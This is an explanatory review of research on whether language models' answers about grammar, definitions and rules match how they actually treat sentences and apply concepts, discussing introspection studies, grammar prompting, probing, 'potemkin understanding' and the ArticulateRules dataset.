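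Such biases strongly affected the results of an early study, *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy* (2023). Dentella, Günther and Leivada gave three OpenAI models of the GPT-3 era 80 sentences, one at a time, and asked "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" Half the sentences were ungrammatical, and the researchers asked about each one ten times. The models were right 57.2% of the time, while answering "yes" to everything would have scored 50%. They said "yes" 74.7% of the time, and none of them beat chance on the ungrammatical sentences as a whole. They also changed their answer when asked again in roughly a fifth of cases. The researchers reported a stark contrast with 80 native speakers who judged the same sentences, and concluded that there was no good reason to adopt such models as theories of human language.

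The models are long out of date, and the study's method is also flawed. A model with a strong bias towards "yes" may accept both "The keys are" and "The keys is" while being much more confident about the first. Comparing its answers to the two sentences would show this difference, which the yes-or-no answers alone would miss. A poor score on single questions may therefore reflect a bias towards "yes" rather than a lack of grammatical knowledge.

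### Does a model's answer reflect its own probabilities?

In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) put both kinds of question to 21 open models from the Llama, Qwen, OLMo and Mistral families, with between 1.5 and 405 billion parameters. Of their 1,048 minimal pairs, 670 came from BLiMP, a large collection of English pairs that covers 67 kinds of contrast, and 378 came from articles in a linguistics journal. They worded the metalinguistic question in eight ways, some asking which sentence was grammatical or acceptable and others asking which one the model would produce.

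All the models scored above chance with both methods. Those under 70 billion parameters did better when the researchers compared probabilities, and the larger ones did better when asked. But a model often got a pair right with one method and wrong with the other. Song and colleagues measured the agreement between the methods as a Cohen's kappa of about 0.25, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

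For example, suppose a model gets 90 of 100 pairs right by each method. If the errors are unrelated, the two methods will both be wrong on about one pair, and they will agree on 82 pairs, because both are usually right. If they are both wrong on three pairs, they agree on 86, and kappa is (86 − 82) / (100 − 82) = 0.22. This model answers questions about grammar well, but it also answers correctly on seven of the ten pairs where its probabilities favour the wrong sentence, so those errors usually can't be detected from its answers.

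Even close agreement between a model's answers about grammar and the way it treats sentences would not show that the model knows its own preferences. The invented example below uses two models, A and B. Each number is the strength of a preference for the grammatical sentence.

| Sentence pair | A's answer when asked | A's log probability gap | B's log probability gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 1 |
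| Second | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Third | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Fourth | 4 | 4 | 3 |

Every number is positive, so both models get every pair right by every method. A's answers correlate strongly with A's probabilities, at 0.8, but they correlate just as strongly with the probabilities of B, which A has no access to. This is probably because some errors in English are more obvious than others, and any competent model will be more confident about those. If so, A's answers show that it has learned English grammar, but not that it can report how it treats the sentences itself.

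Song and colleagues therefore looked for privileged access, meaning knowledge a model has of its own states or behaviour that an outsider with the same evidence would lack. They correlated each model's prompted answers with its own probabilities and with those of every other model. A higher correlation with its own probabilities is not enough to show privileged access, because the other model may simply be very different. A model with 405 billion parameters will probably predict its own preferences better than those of a model with 1.5 billion, even if it has no insight into either. They needed to know whether a model predicts itself better than it predicts a very similar model.

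They measured the similarity between two models in two ways. The first ranked model pairs by type, from most to least similar: a model with itself, two versions trained from different random seeds, a chat model with its base model, members of the same family, and unrelated models. The second was the correlation between the two models' log probability gaps, which involves no prompting. They then used a regression to estimate whether pairing a model with itself added anything beyond what similarity predicted. For this analysis, they kept the 294 sentence pairs on which at least 5% of models disagreed, since pairs that every model gets right provide little evidence about self-knowledge.

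A model's answers about grammar matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of similar models. Even within a single model, the correlation between answers and probabilities never exceeded 0.25. The answers were not random, since they matched the probabilities of similar models somewhat better than those of dissimilar ones. But after the regression controlled for similarity, the match between a model's answers and its own probabilities was slightly lower than expected. The OLMo models offer the closest comparison, because some differ only in their random seed, which sets the order of the training data. On average, an OLMo model's answers had a correlation of about 0.14 with the probabilities of other OLMo models and 0.13 with its own.

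One objection is that five of the eight prompts asked about English rather than about the model. When asked about English, a model with accurate information about both the rule and its own errors should still answer that "are" is correct, even if it tends to write "is". The other three prompts asked about the model, for example "Which sentence are you, as a large language model, more likely to produce?" The main analysis averages over all eight prompts, so it could understate self-knowledge that appears only in answers to those three.

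The second experiment partly addresses this objection, because some of its texts had no correct continuation. The models had to choose between two words to continue each text. For ordinary sentences from Wikipedia and the news, the choice was easy. After a sentence about Van Gogh declaring his love and proposing, for example, the options were "marriage" and "fielder". But Song and colleagues also used nonsense sentences and random strings of words, where neither option is correct. Knowledge of English helps little there, so a model's ability to track its own preferences should have been easier to detect. The regression again showed no advantage for a model predicting itself in any of the four sets of texts.

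This is good evidence against privileged access in these models, but it doesn't show whether today's chat models have it. The OLMo models in the closest comparison are base models with 7 or 13 billion parameters, not fine-tuned to answer questions. An analysis restricted to models with at least 70 billion parameters found no effect either, but none of those models had a counterpart that differed only in its random seed. Song and colleagues acknowledge that larger, closed models might behave differently. Other researchers have reported self-knowledge outside grammar in models trained specifically to predict their own outputs.

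### Stating a rule and then ignoring it

A model's verdicts can also conflict with the rule it states. Scheinberg, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Explain-then-Process*, begin with two sentences that they gave to Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

- Only a popsicle that Danielle admires ever freezes.
- A popsicle that only Danielle admires ever freezes.

The word "ever" is a negative polarity item, so it needs a word such as "not" or "only" in the right structural position to license it. In the first sentence, "only" applies to the whole subject and licenses "ever". In the second, "only" belongs to the clause about Danielle, so it cannot license "ever". In its chain of thought, Sonnet paraphrased both sentences, noted that each contained "only" and "ever", judged both grammatical and chose the second because it found it clearer. Scheinberg and colleagues suspect that paraphrasing led to the error, because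 a paraphrase roughly preserves a sentence's meaning but discards the structure on which the rule depends.

In their remedy, grammar prompting, a large model first writes an explanation of the relevant rule in about 250 words, which the researchers then put before the question about each minimal pair. They tested this on English pairs from BLiMP and on comparable collections for Chinese (SLING) and Russian (RuBLiMP), keeping mainly the contrasts that had been hard for GPT-4o. The large models were GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the small ones were GPT-3.5, Claude Haiku and a Llama model. The table gives their average accuracy over the three languages, in percent.

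| What the prompt adds to the question | Small models | Large models | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 88.0 | 13.0 |
| A request to reason step by step | 76.2 | 90.7 | 14.5 |
| The explanation of the rule | 84.8 | 95.2 | 10.4 |
| The explanation and the request | 90.4 | 96.2 | 5.8 |

The gap between the large and small models fell from 13.0 to 5.8 points only when they had both the explanation and step-by-step reasoning. In English, the explanation alone widened the gap from 12.9 to 17.4 points because the large models gained more from it than the small ones. Reasoning without the explanation barely helped the small models.

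The gains depended on the kind of rule. In Chinese, the word "haishi", which joins the options in an either-or question, cannot occur with the question particle "ma". GPT-3.5 chose the right sentence only 18.7% of the time, far below chance, so it consistently preferred the wrong one. After reading an explanation by Sonnet, it was right every time. Accuracy improved much less on English island constraints, which restrict where a question word can come from. GPT-4o went from 77.2% to about 82% at best. To apply those rules, a model has to identify the phrases in the sentence correctly, which an explanation doesn't do for it.

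Two controls help explain why the method works. GPT-4o scored 75.8% on the English pairs when given an explanation of an irrelevant construction, compared with 90.2% when given the relevant one, so the content of the explanation matters. The researchers also gave the models a small textbook with the explanations for all the English contrasts. GPT-4o scored only 77.8% with it, so having the correct rule in the prompt is evidently not enough if the model must also work out which rule applies.

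This suggests a modest interpretation of the improvement, in which a model can state a rule when someone names the topic, and can often apply the rule when it is in the prompt, but doesn't reliably recall the right rule when judging a sentence. Its ability to state a rule is therefore poor evidence that it follows the rule when judging sentences unaided.

However, the models may not have already known the rules. The prompt for each explanation included sample pairs labelled "good" and "bad", which gave the model writing it some evidence to use. That model was also usually different from the one that judged the sentences. For example, GPT-3.5 improved when given Sonnet's explanations, but we learn little from this about what GPT-3.5 could have explained itself.

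The clearest case is Sonnet, whose accuracy on the English pairs rose from 79.8% to 90.3% when it was given its own explanations. On negative polarity items, its accuracy rose from 75.7% to 96.7%, and to 100% with step-by-step reasoning. On ellipsis, where a sentence leaves out words that the reader can supply, Sonnet's own explanation lowered its accuracy from 81.0% to 77.0%, and to 62.0% with step-by-step reasoning, whereas an explanation by OpenAI's o1 raised it to 98.0%. Sonnet's unaided judgments about ellipsis were evidently better than the rule it wrote, or at least better than its application of that rule.

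When the prompt contained three labelled pairs instead of a rule, Sonnet scored 97.3% in English and GPT-4o 94.5%, higher than either model scored with any of the explanations. The small models did better with the explanations than with the examples. All these scores measure answers to questions. Scheinberg and colleagues did not measure string probabilities, so we don't know whether reading a rule also changes which sentences a model is likely to write.

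### Is probability the right measure?

Song and colleagues treat the probabilities as the truth about what a model knows, against which its answers can be right or wrong. For grammar, this is open to dispute. The probability of a sentence also depends on its length, on how common its words are and on whether it describes something likely. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, illustrate the problem with a pair of examples. One, "The key to the cabinets are on the table", is ungrammatical, but people do make this mistake, and they often talk about keys on tables. The other describes a cabinet key too rusty to go into its lock. It is grammatical, but people are less likely to write it because it is long and unusual in meaning. Minimal pairs reduce this problem because the two sentences share nearly all their words, but they may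 not eliminate it, since swapping even one word can change how common or plausible a sentence is.

Wang and colleagues looked for grammaticality in the activations instead. They took 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books, then made damaged copies by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. For example, "Have you been reading Spencer?" became "you reading Spencer Have been?" They then trained a linear probe, a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the activations at the end of a sentence. Training changes only the probe's weights, not the language model, so that intact sentences score high and damaged ones low.

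They did this for six base models and tested the probes on sets of sentences written by linguists, with errors subtler than shuffled words. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the probe picked the grammatical member of a BLiMP pair about 84% of the time, compared with 78% for string probability adjusted for length. The difference was larger when sentences were not matched in pairs. If we draw one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence at random from BLiMP, the probe scores the grammatical one higher 76% of the time, compared with about 61% for probability.

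The probe's advantage depended on the construction. On subject-verb agreement, the probe was right in 94% of pairs, while comparing probabilities gave the right answer in 82%. So in at least 12% of pairs, the activations contained enough information to identify the right verb, but the model gave the wrong one a higher probability. On ellipsis, the probe was less accurate than comparing probabilities, at 78% against 86%.

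Two findings suggest that the probes don't merely recover string probability. When both sentences were grammatical but one was more plausible, as with "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle", the probes were worse than string probability at identifying the more plausible one. The correlation between probe scores and probabilities was also only 0.09 to 0.47 across the six models and three English collections.

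Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, tested the same worry more directly on 25 base models. Their even simpler probe subtracts the average activations for ungrammatical sentences from the average for grammatical ones, then checks which side of the resulting divide a new sentence falls on. In one condition, they built the probe from improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. A probe that had learned to detect probability should then have failed on new sentences, but the largest average loss of accuracy in any model was 3.2 percentage points.

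Li and Kim also found that probability was more accurate than the probe on minimal pairs in small models, while in larger ones the probe was about as accurate and sometimes more so. In nearly every model, some contrasts were easier to detect with the probe and others with probability. They infer that a model's activations can encode grammatical information that its output probabilities do not reflect.

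However, a probe shows that information is present, not that the model uses it. Researchers chose the labels and trained the classifier, and the distinction they extract may play no part in how the model picks its next word. To show that the model uses the distinction, they would have to change the relevant activations and observe the effect, as Yao and colleagues did for the subject's grammatical number.

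Probability is the right measure for behaviour match, because the software draws the model's words from those probabilities. If a model's answer is that "are" is correct but it gives "is" the higher probability, the answer does not fit what the model tends to write, whatever a probe finds in its activations. Probability is less suited to the broader question of whether a model distinguishes grammatical from ungrammatical sentences at all, because it can underestimate this ability. The weak agreement that Song and colleagues found therefore does not show that prompted answers are detached from everything the model has learned about grammar, since the answers might draw on the information that the probes detect.

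Nobody has yet checked pair by pair whether models' answers about grammar match the way they treat sentences. Wang and colleagues compared their probes with prompted yes-or-no answers, and the probes were more accurate for every model and collection. But they compared total scores, which don't show whether the two methods fail on the same sentences. Both probing studies also deliberately left out chat models, the ones people ask for explanations.

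### One system or two?

Futrell and Mahowald suggest that models may use an "entirely different system" to answer explicit questions about language, but they did not test this. They raised the possibility in reply to critics who had asked models whether "Glarts glarts glart glarts glarts" is grammatical if "glart" can mean both a kind of alien and the act of pleasing. Recent versions of ChatGPT and Claude handled the question very well when Futrell and Mahowald tried it.

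The low agreement between answers and probabilities fits this idea, and Song and colleagues conclude that models' explicit knowledge of grammar is dissociated from the knowledge they use to produce sentences. But a single system could produce the same result. To answer a metalinguistic question, a model has to understand the instruction, keep track of which sentence is which and match its judgment to the label "1" or "2". Each step can introduce errors unrelated to grammar. Song and colleagues found that larger models' answers tended to correlate better with larger models' probabilities, and they suggest that larger models understand the prompts better. If so, at least part of the mismatch comes from difficulty understanding the prompts.

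"Entirely different" is also probably too strong. The model processes the sentence inside the question with the same weights that it uses for any other text, and Li and Kim could detect an error in the activations at the word where the sentence goes wrong. An answer given a few tokens later very likely uses some of this information. More plausibly, both tasks share the initial processing of the sentence and then diverge, with the answer depending partly on memorized statements about grammar.

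Interventions on a chat model that does both tasks well would give better evidence. The table simplifies the predictions, and the real answer may lie between its two columns.

| Intervention | If one system does both | If there are two systems |
|---|---|---|
| Disable the components that make the model write "are" after "The keys to the cabinet" | Its verdicts on such sentences get worse too | Its verdicts stay about as good |
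| Look for components that affect only its verdicts on grammar | Disabling any that harm the verdicts also harms its verbs, or its answers to all kinds of questions | Disabling some of them harms the verdicts and leaves its verbs and other answers intact |
| Teach it a new agreement rule through questions and answers alone | It starts to follow the rule in its own writing | It gives the new verdicts and writes as before |

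The first two interventions are most informative together. If disabling some components damaged the model's verbs but spared its verdicts, the verdicts might simply be easier and survive more damage. If disabling other components damaged the verdicts but spared the verbs, that explanation would fail, and the claim that there are two systems would have real support. Neuropsychologists reason the same way when two patients with different injuries each keep an ability the other has lost. The training experiment is easier to carry out but harder to interpret, because a model might learn to give the new verdicts through a shortcut even if it had previously used one system for both.

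## Can a model define a concept correctly and still misapply it?

GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It then had to fill in the missing last word of the third line of a poem in that scheme. The first line ended in "out", the second in "frost" and the fourth in "lost". GPT-4o supplied "soft". When asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it correctly answered that it doesn't.

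*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues, 2025) calls defining a concept correctly but misapplying it "potemkin understanding", after the sham villages that Potemkin is said to have built to look prosperous from a distance. In the earlier grammar experiments, models had stated a rule and then failed to apply it when they judged sentences. Mancoridis and colleagues tested models on concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and concluded more broadly that exams written for people cannot show whether a model understands a subject.

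### Why a few questions are enough for people

A teacher can test whether a student understands haikus without showing the student every poem ever written. Mancoridis and colleagues explain why by treating a concept as a rule for sorting texts. Let X be the set of all texts relevant to the concept, including possible definitions and examples. An interpretation of the concept is a function f that assigns 1 to a text in X if the text is valid under that interpretation and 0 otherwise. The correct interpretation is f*.

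In principle there are countless ways to get a concept wrong, but people use only a few of them, and they are consistent about it. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will write every haiku with the same mistake. The researchers write F_h for the set of interpretations that people can have. Because this set is small, a few well-chosen questions can rule out all its mistaken members. They call such a group of questions a keystone. Formally, a keystone is a minimal set S such that:

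if f is in F_h and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

In the invented example below, people can understand haikus in only three ways, and a model understands them in a fourth.

| Interpretation | The definition "lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables" | A 5-7-5 poem | A 5-8-5 poem | A 4-7-5 poem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A person who believes in 5-8-5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
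| A person who accepts any three short lines | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A model | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The definition alone is a keystone, because neither of the mistaken people accepts it. The model accepts it and sorts the first two poems correctly, but also counts the 4-7-5 poem as a haiku. No person in the example gives that combination of answers. The model therefore has potemkin understanding, and the 4-7-5 poem is a potemkin, a case it gets wrong despite passing the keystone.

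Keystones are valid tests of models when F_l, the set of interpretations that models can have, equals F_h, the human set. This condition is stricter than necessary, because keystones would still be valid if models lacked some human misunderstandings, as long as none of the models' own misunderstandings passed. But an exam designed to catch human errors may miss errors that people don't make.

A model that gets 95% on a random sample of questions from an AP exam, a standardised test for American school students, should still get about 95% on other questions of the same kind. But it is risky to infer that the model will also use the concepts correctly elsewhere. Vafa and Mullainathan, two of the paper's four authors, have raised a similar doubt about models that predict planetary orbits.

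### Testing definitions against uses

The researchers chose 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques such as the haiku, 9 ideas from game theory such as the zero-sum game, and 11 psychological biases such as the sunk cost fallacy, in which someone persists with a failing project because of what they have already put into it. Seven models defined each concept, and the researchers themselves judged the 224 definitions. A definition of the Shakespearean sonnet, for instance, had to give both the rhyme scheme and the metre. The models got 94.2% of the definitions right.

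A correct definition served as the keystone. For each concept that a model had defined correctly, the researchers then measured how well it did on three tasks:

- **Classification.** The model had to decide whether an example was a true instance of the concept. Some of the poems came from competitions held after the models' training data ended, and economics PhD students wrote the examples for game theory. For the biases, the researchers took 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Three psychologists judged whether each post showed a given bias, and the majority decided.
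- **Generation.** The model had to produce an instance that met extra conditions. It might have to write an example of a literary technique that is about friendship, uses dialogue and includes the word "gravity".
- **Editing.** The model had to turn an example into an instance of the concept, or into something that isn't one. It might fill a gap in a haiku, or add a line to a Reddit post that makes the writer's bias obvious.

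For generation and editing, the "potemkin rate" that Mancoridis and colleagues report is simply the share of wrong answers. For classification, where guessing would be right half the time, they double it:

potemkin rate = 2 × (1 − accuracy)

So an accuracy of 75% gives a rate of 0.5, and 50% gives a rate of 1. The table shows the published classification rates next to the plain error rates.

| Model | Classification, published rate | Classification errors | Generation errors | Editing errors |
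|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 0.57 | 28.5% | 43% | 36% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.49 | 24.5% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 26.5% | 38% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.54 | 27% | 41% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.57 | 28.5% | 38% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 23.5% | 39% | 52% |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.66 | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| Overall | 0.55 | 27.5% | 40% | 40% |

One table in the conference version gives the overall classification rate as 0.44, but the seven models' rates average 0.55, the overall figure given in the paper's appendix.

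Doubling the error rate makes sense as a correction for guessing. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest. It gets half its guesses wrong, so its error rate is (1 − k)/2, and doubling this gives 1 − k, the share of questions on which it guessed. However, the researchers also describe the potemkin rate as the percentage of questions answered incorrectly, which is not true for classification. A reader who takes the 0.55 at face value will think the models misclassified 55% of the examples, twice the real figure. Printing 0.55 beside 0.40 also makes classification look like the hardest task, although the models made fewer errors on it than on the other two. Halving all the rates would be just as misleading, because the 0.40 for generation and editing is already a plain error rate.

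### Where the errors came from

Error rates also differ widely between domains, which the overall figures don't show. The next table averages the seven models' error rates within each domain, with the classification rates halved.

| Domain | Classification | Generation | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |

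In game theory, the models were fairly good at recognising instances of a concept and bad at producing them, but for the psychological biases it was the other way round.

The extra conditions probably explain part of the trouble with game theory. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no player can do better without another doing worse. To apply this concept, a model had to write a three-by-three payoff table with an exact number of Pareto optimal outcomes, so it could understand the concept and still get the count wrong. The prompt could also forbid repeated numbers. For symmetric games, that ban appears impossible to obey if taken literally, because two players who choose the same strategy must receive the same payoff. This contradiction affects at most one of the nine responses from each model, so it can't account for the 71%. Gemini and Qwen2-VL failed on every concept they had defined correctly.

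Some of the models' 35% on the biases may reflect hard cases rather than an inability to apply the definition. In one Reddit post, a 19-year-old worried because his girlfriend kept her phone private. The psychologists had to decide whether he showed "naive cynicism", the assumption that other people's motives are more selfish than one's own, and competent readers could disagree about the answer.

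The comparisons between models are also rough. Each model generated only one response per concept, so its generation score has a standard error of about nine percentage points. Claude's lead over Qwen2-VL is too large to be due to chance, but its lead over GPT-4o may be due to chance. About 80% of the editing responses came from game theory, so the overall editing score mostly reflects that domain. Although Mancoridis and colleagues call potemkins ubiquitous, Claude made no mistakes when it generated or edited examples of biases.

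### Do people make the same mistakes?

The formal argument depends on the claim that no person who can define a concept would misapply it as the models do. The researchers did not test this by giving people the same tasks. They argue from examples, some of which are persuasive. GPT-4o stated that two sides of a triangle must together be longer than the third, then gave an impossible length for the third side of a triangle whose other sides are 7 and 2. Any number between 5 and 9 would have worked. Another model offered "glow" and "leather" as a slant rhyme, meaning a pair of words that nearly rhyme. As an example of the sunk cost fallacy, a model proposed "I don't want to waste any more time arguing about this", which is closer to the opposite.

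But the researchers picked several of these examples because people typically wouldn't make such mistakes, and at least one of those choices is debatable. The spotlight effect is the tendency to overestimate how much others notice us. To illustrate it, a model wrote a post whose writer says that all eyes seem to be on them but admits that this probably isn't true. The admission spoils the example because the writer is no longer overestimating how much others notice, but a person in a hurry could easily have written the same thing.

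People also define concepts correctly and then misapply them. Students memorise definitions for an exam and then fail to apply them, and someone who understands haikus may miscount the syllables in one. The framework doesn't allow for such slips, because an interpretation gives every text a fixed value and a single careless answer makes f differ from f*. People would have a potemkin rate above zero if we counted their errors in the same way. It would probably be lower than the models' rate, but without human scores we can't say by how much.

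Mancoridis and colleagues partly anticipate the objection about memorised definitions. They grant that we may not trust a student who can recite the quadratic formula until we have seen the student use it a few times. They therefore simulated larger keystones, which required a correct definition and up to four correct classifications, and counted a concept as understood if the model then got ten more classifications right. Models met this standard 19% of the time after a correct definition alone, and 40% of the time when four correct classifications were also required. Mancoridis and colleagues call the improvement modest, but ten correct answers out of ten is a demanding standard. A model with an independent 91% chance of getting each question right would meet it only about 39% of the time. The larger keystones may therefore have selected cases in which the models used the concepts fairly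 well.

Even after these corrections, the gap between definition and use remains large. The models got about 6% of the definitions wrong. On the concepts they had defined correctly, they misclassified more than a quarter of the examples and failed 40% of the generation and editing tasks. A correct definition was weak evidence that these models would use the concept correctly, whether or not people have a milder form of the same problem. The conclusion that exams are valid for people but not for models is less well supported, because it depends on a comparison with people that the researchers didn't make.

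As in the experiments with grammar prompting, the gap probably arises because a model that can state a definition when asked doesn't reliably recall it when it has to use it. The classification question names the concept without repeating the definition.

### Models that grade their own examples

A model can misapply a concept because its idea of the concept is wrong but consistent, or because it has conflicting ideas of it. To tell these apart, Mancoridis and colleagues had nine models write five instances and five non-instances of each of the 32 concepts. In a separate conversation, each model then judged whether its own example was an instance. A model might write "time" and "mine" as a slant rhyme and later deny that they are one, which the researchers call incoherence. The test doesn't need people to grade the answers, but it doesn't measure correctness, since a model that takes "glow"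 and "leather" for a slant rhyme both times gets a perfect score.

They then used the same idea to estimate potemkin rates automatically. They took questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic subjects, and kept only those the model answered correctly. For each one, the model wrote five related questions and answered them. It also wrote a second version of each answer with a subtle error, because a judge that approves everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Finally, the same model graded the answers in new conversations. It should have accepted the original answers and rejected the altered ones.

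In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 correctly answered a question about second cousins. It then wrote a question about two people, one of whom says "My dad's grandpa and your mom's grandpa were brothers", and correctly answered that they are third cousins, but wrongly rejected this answer when grading it. The grandchildren of siblings are second cousins, but these two people are great-grandchildren of two brothers, which makes them third cousins.

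The researchers count such a disagreement as a failure of understanding wherever the error lies. They call the resulting rate a lower bound because the method misses every case in which the model gives a wrong answer and then approves it. They doubled both scores, as they had for classification, but the table gives the undoubled percentages.

| Model | Own examples misjudged | Answers graded contrary to expectation |
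|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 9.5% | 41% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30.5% | 18% |
| GPT-4o | 32% | 23% |
| o1-mini | 8% | 33% |
| o3-mini | 1.5% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4.5% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.5% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2% | 25% |
| Qwen2-VL | 6.5% | 41% |
| Overall | 11% | 31% |

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet contradicted themselves on almost a third of their own examples. On game theory, Claude did so about half the time, no better than chance. It is hard to attribute this to an inflated statistic or an unfair answer key, because the models both supplied the examples and judged them.

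Mancoridis and colleagues conclude more generally that the models' failures reflect incoherence, but that conclusion fits these two models much better than the others. DeepSeek-R1 misclassified 23.5% of the benchmark's examples but only 2% of its own. It may have had wrong but stable ideas of some concepts, or its own examples may have been easy textbook cases while the benchmark contained harder ones. The self-grading test can't distinguish these explanations.

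The lower bound is less convincing. Its published value of 0.62 means that 31% of the grades were unexpected, not that the models failed at least 62% of the time. Some of the unexpected grades may also have little to do with the concept. The judge had to accept an answer only if all its reasoning was correct, so it could rightly reject a correct final answer for a flaw in the working. The method would also record a potemkin if a model tried to insert an error but produced another correct answer, which the judge rightly accepted. In that case the model failed to write a wrong answer on request, which is a different skill from using the concept.

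The three models that use a chain of thought (o1-mini, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1) misjudged few of their own examples but did no better than the other models on the second test. DeepSeek-R1 did worse on it than DeepSeek-V3 (25% against 19%, where lower is better). Perhaps a model that reasons at length finds more faults in its own answers when told to be strict, but the paper doesn't test this.

### Evidence from newer models

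All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and nobody appears to have rerun the benchmark on their successors. But papers from 2026 have looked for similar gaps.

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) compares how well models judge whether a given answer meets a criterion with how well they list all the answers that meet it. It tested GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 with reasoning switched off. On algorithmic problems, both scored between 0.93 and 0.96 at judging, but GPT-5.1 scored 0.26 lower at listing and Claude only 0.08 lower. On numerical problems, GPT-5.1 had almost no gap, while Claude had one of 0.14. Both had a large gap on code. So newer models can still recognise answers that they fail to produce, much as GPT-4o could tell that "soft" didn't rhyme, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the task. Because reasoning was off, these figures may understate what the models can do in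 ordinary use.

The gap varies as much in psychology. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compares how well models recognise what a character in a story knows or believes with how well they use this to predict or judge the character's behaviour. For example, a model might recognise that a shopper doesn't know the milk is sour, yet predict that she will put it back on the shelf. On the SimpleToM stories, a Llama model recognised the mental state 99.4% of the time but answered 27.5% of the applied questions correctly. Gaps on that set ranged from 21 to 72 percentage points. On another set, OpenToM, no gap was larger than 8.5 points, and on a third, a Qwen model did better at an application task than at the recognition task. Changing the prompts recovered part of the lost accuracy, which suggests that the models had some of the ability but didn't use it by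 default.

Models may also be less reliable at defining terms than the 94.2% suggests. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) tested whether models detect errors planted in definitions. For example, one definition says that a standby component takes over when a failure occurs "in a primary element", and the falsified version omits those four words. All the models missed the error in 69 of the falsified definitions. In another 78 cases, both reasoning models accepted a false definition that at least one non-reasoning model rejected. That count includes only cases where the reasoning models did worse, so it doesn't show that reasoning makes models worse overall. In some of these cases, though, the reasoning model identified the problem in its chain of thought, then dismissed it and accepted the definition.

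## Can a model state a rule it has learned from examples or training?

A chat model can define a haiku because its training text contains many definitions of haikus. To test whether a model can describe its own behaviour, researchers need a rule that nobody has stated to it. They can put labelled examples in the prompt and let the model find the pattern (in-context learning), or fine-tune the model on thousands of examples.

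Suppose the rule is that a list of words is labelled "True" if it contains "lizard". When the examples are in the prompt, a model can infer the rule from them when it is asked to state it, so its answer may be right even if something else determined the labels it gave. After fine-tuning, the prompt can contain only the question, so a correct answer has to come from whatever training changed in the model or from a lucky guess.

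### Rules in the prompt

*Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* (Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans, 2024) introduced an early test of the first kind, a dataset called ArticulateRules. It is built from lists of five words or digits, such as "pig dog 4 cat lizard", which a program labels "True" or "False" by a simple rule. The rules come from 29 templates, such as "contains the word W", "starts with the word W" and "contains a digit", and the program fills in a different word for W each time.

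Before asking a model for the rule, the researchers checked that the model followed it. They tested it on new lists of the same kind and on lists altered in one of 15 ways, such as replacing "cat" with the Spanish "gato", turning "paris" into "parisian", misspelling "receive" or putting a space inside "frog". The altered lists are necessary because ordinary examples can fit more than one rule. If every list is in lower case, the examples don't show whether "DOG" counts as "dog". But no finite set of tests can exclude every alternative. A model might label a list "True" if it contains "lizard" or the made-up word "zyrpluk", and nobody would notice until a list contained "zyrpluk".

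The researchers then asked the model for the rule in two ways. In the multiple-choice version, it picked between two rules, only one of which fitted the examples. In the free-form version, it wrote the rule itself. The standard was behaviour match, so an unexpected answer still counted as correct if it described the model's labels on both ordinary and altered lists.

The table gives each model's accuracy in percent, with 64 labelled examples in the prompt. Curie, Babbage and Ada are smaller models in the GPT-3 family. Guessing would score 50% in every column except the last.

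| Model | Labelling ordinary lists | Labelling altered lists | Choosing the rule | Writing the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100 | 93.1 | 100 | 71.9 |
| GPT-3 | 99.0 | 89.8 | 44.8 | 7.3 |
| Curie | 93.8 | 76.1 | 43.8 | 1.0 |
| Babbage | 91.7 | 72.6 | 51.0 | 0 |
| Ada | 95.8 | 82.2 | 51.0 | 0 |

GPT-3 labelled the lists almost as well as GPT-4 but could rarely write the rule. However, each row covers only the three templates, out of 29, that the model labelled best. With 32 problems per template, GPT-4's 71.9% is 69 correct answers out of 96, and GPT-3's 7.3% is seven. Sherburn and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 fails on around 30% of rules, but that figure is the share of its answers that were wrong on its three best templates, and it is weak evidence about the other 26.

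GPT-4 was also the only chat model in the comparison. The others were base models, which may fail to write a rule because they don't treat the prompt as a request. The researchers grant that instruction training may explain part of GPT-4's lead, but they doubt that it explains all of it, because GPT-3 still did badly after fine-tuning. However, they fine-tuned GPT-3 on labels and rules from their own dataset, which is a poor substitute for general instruction training.

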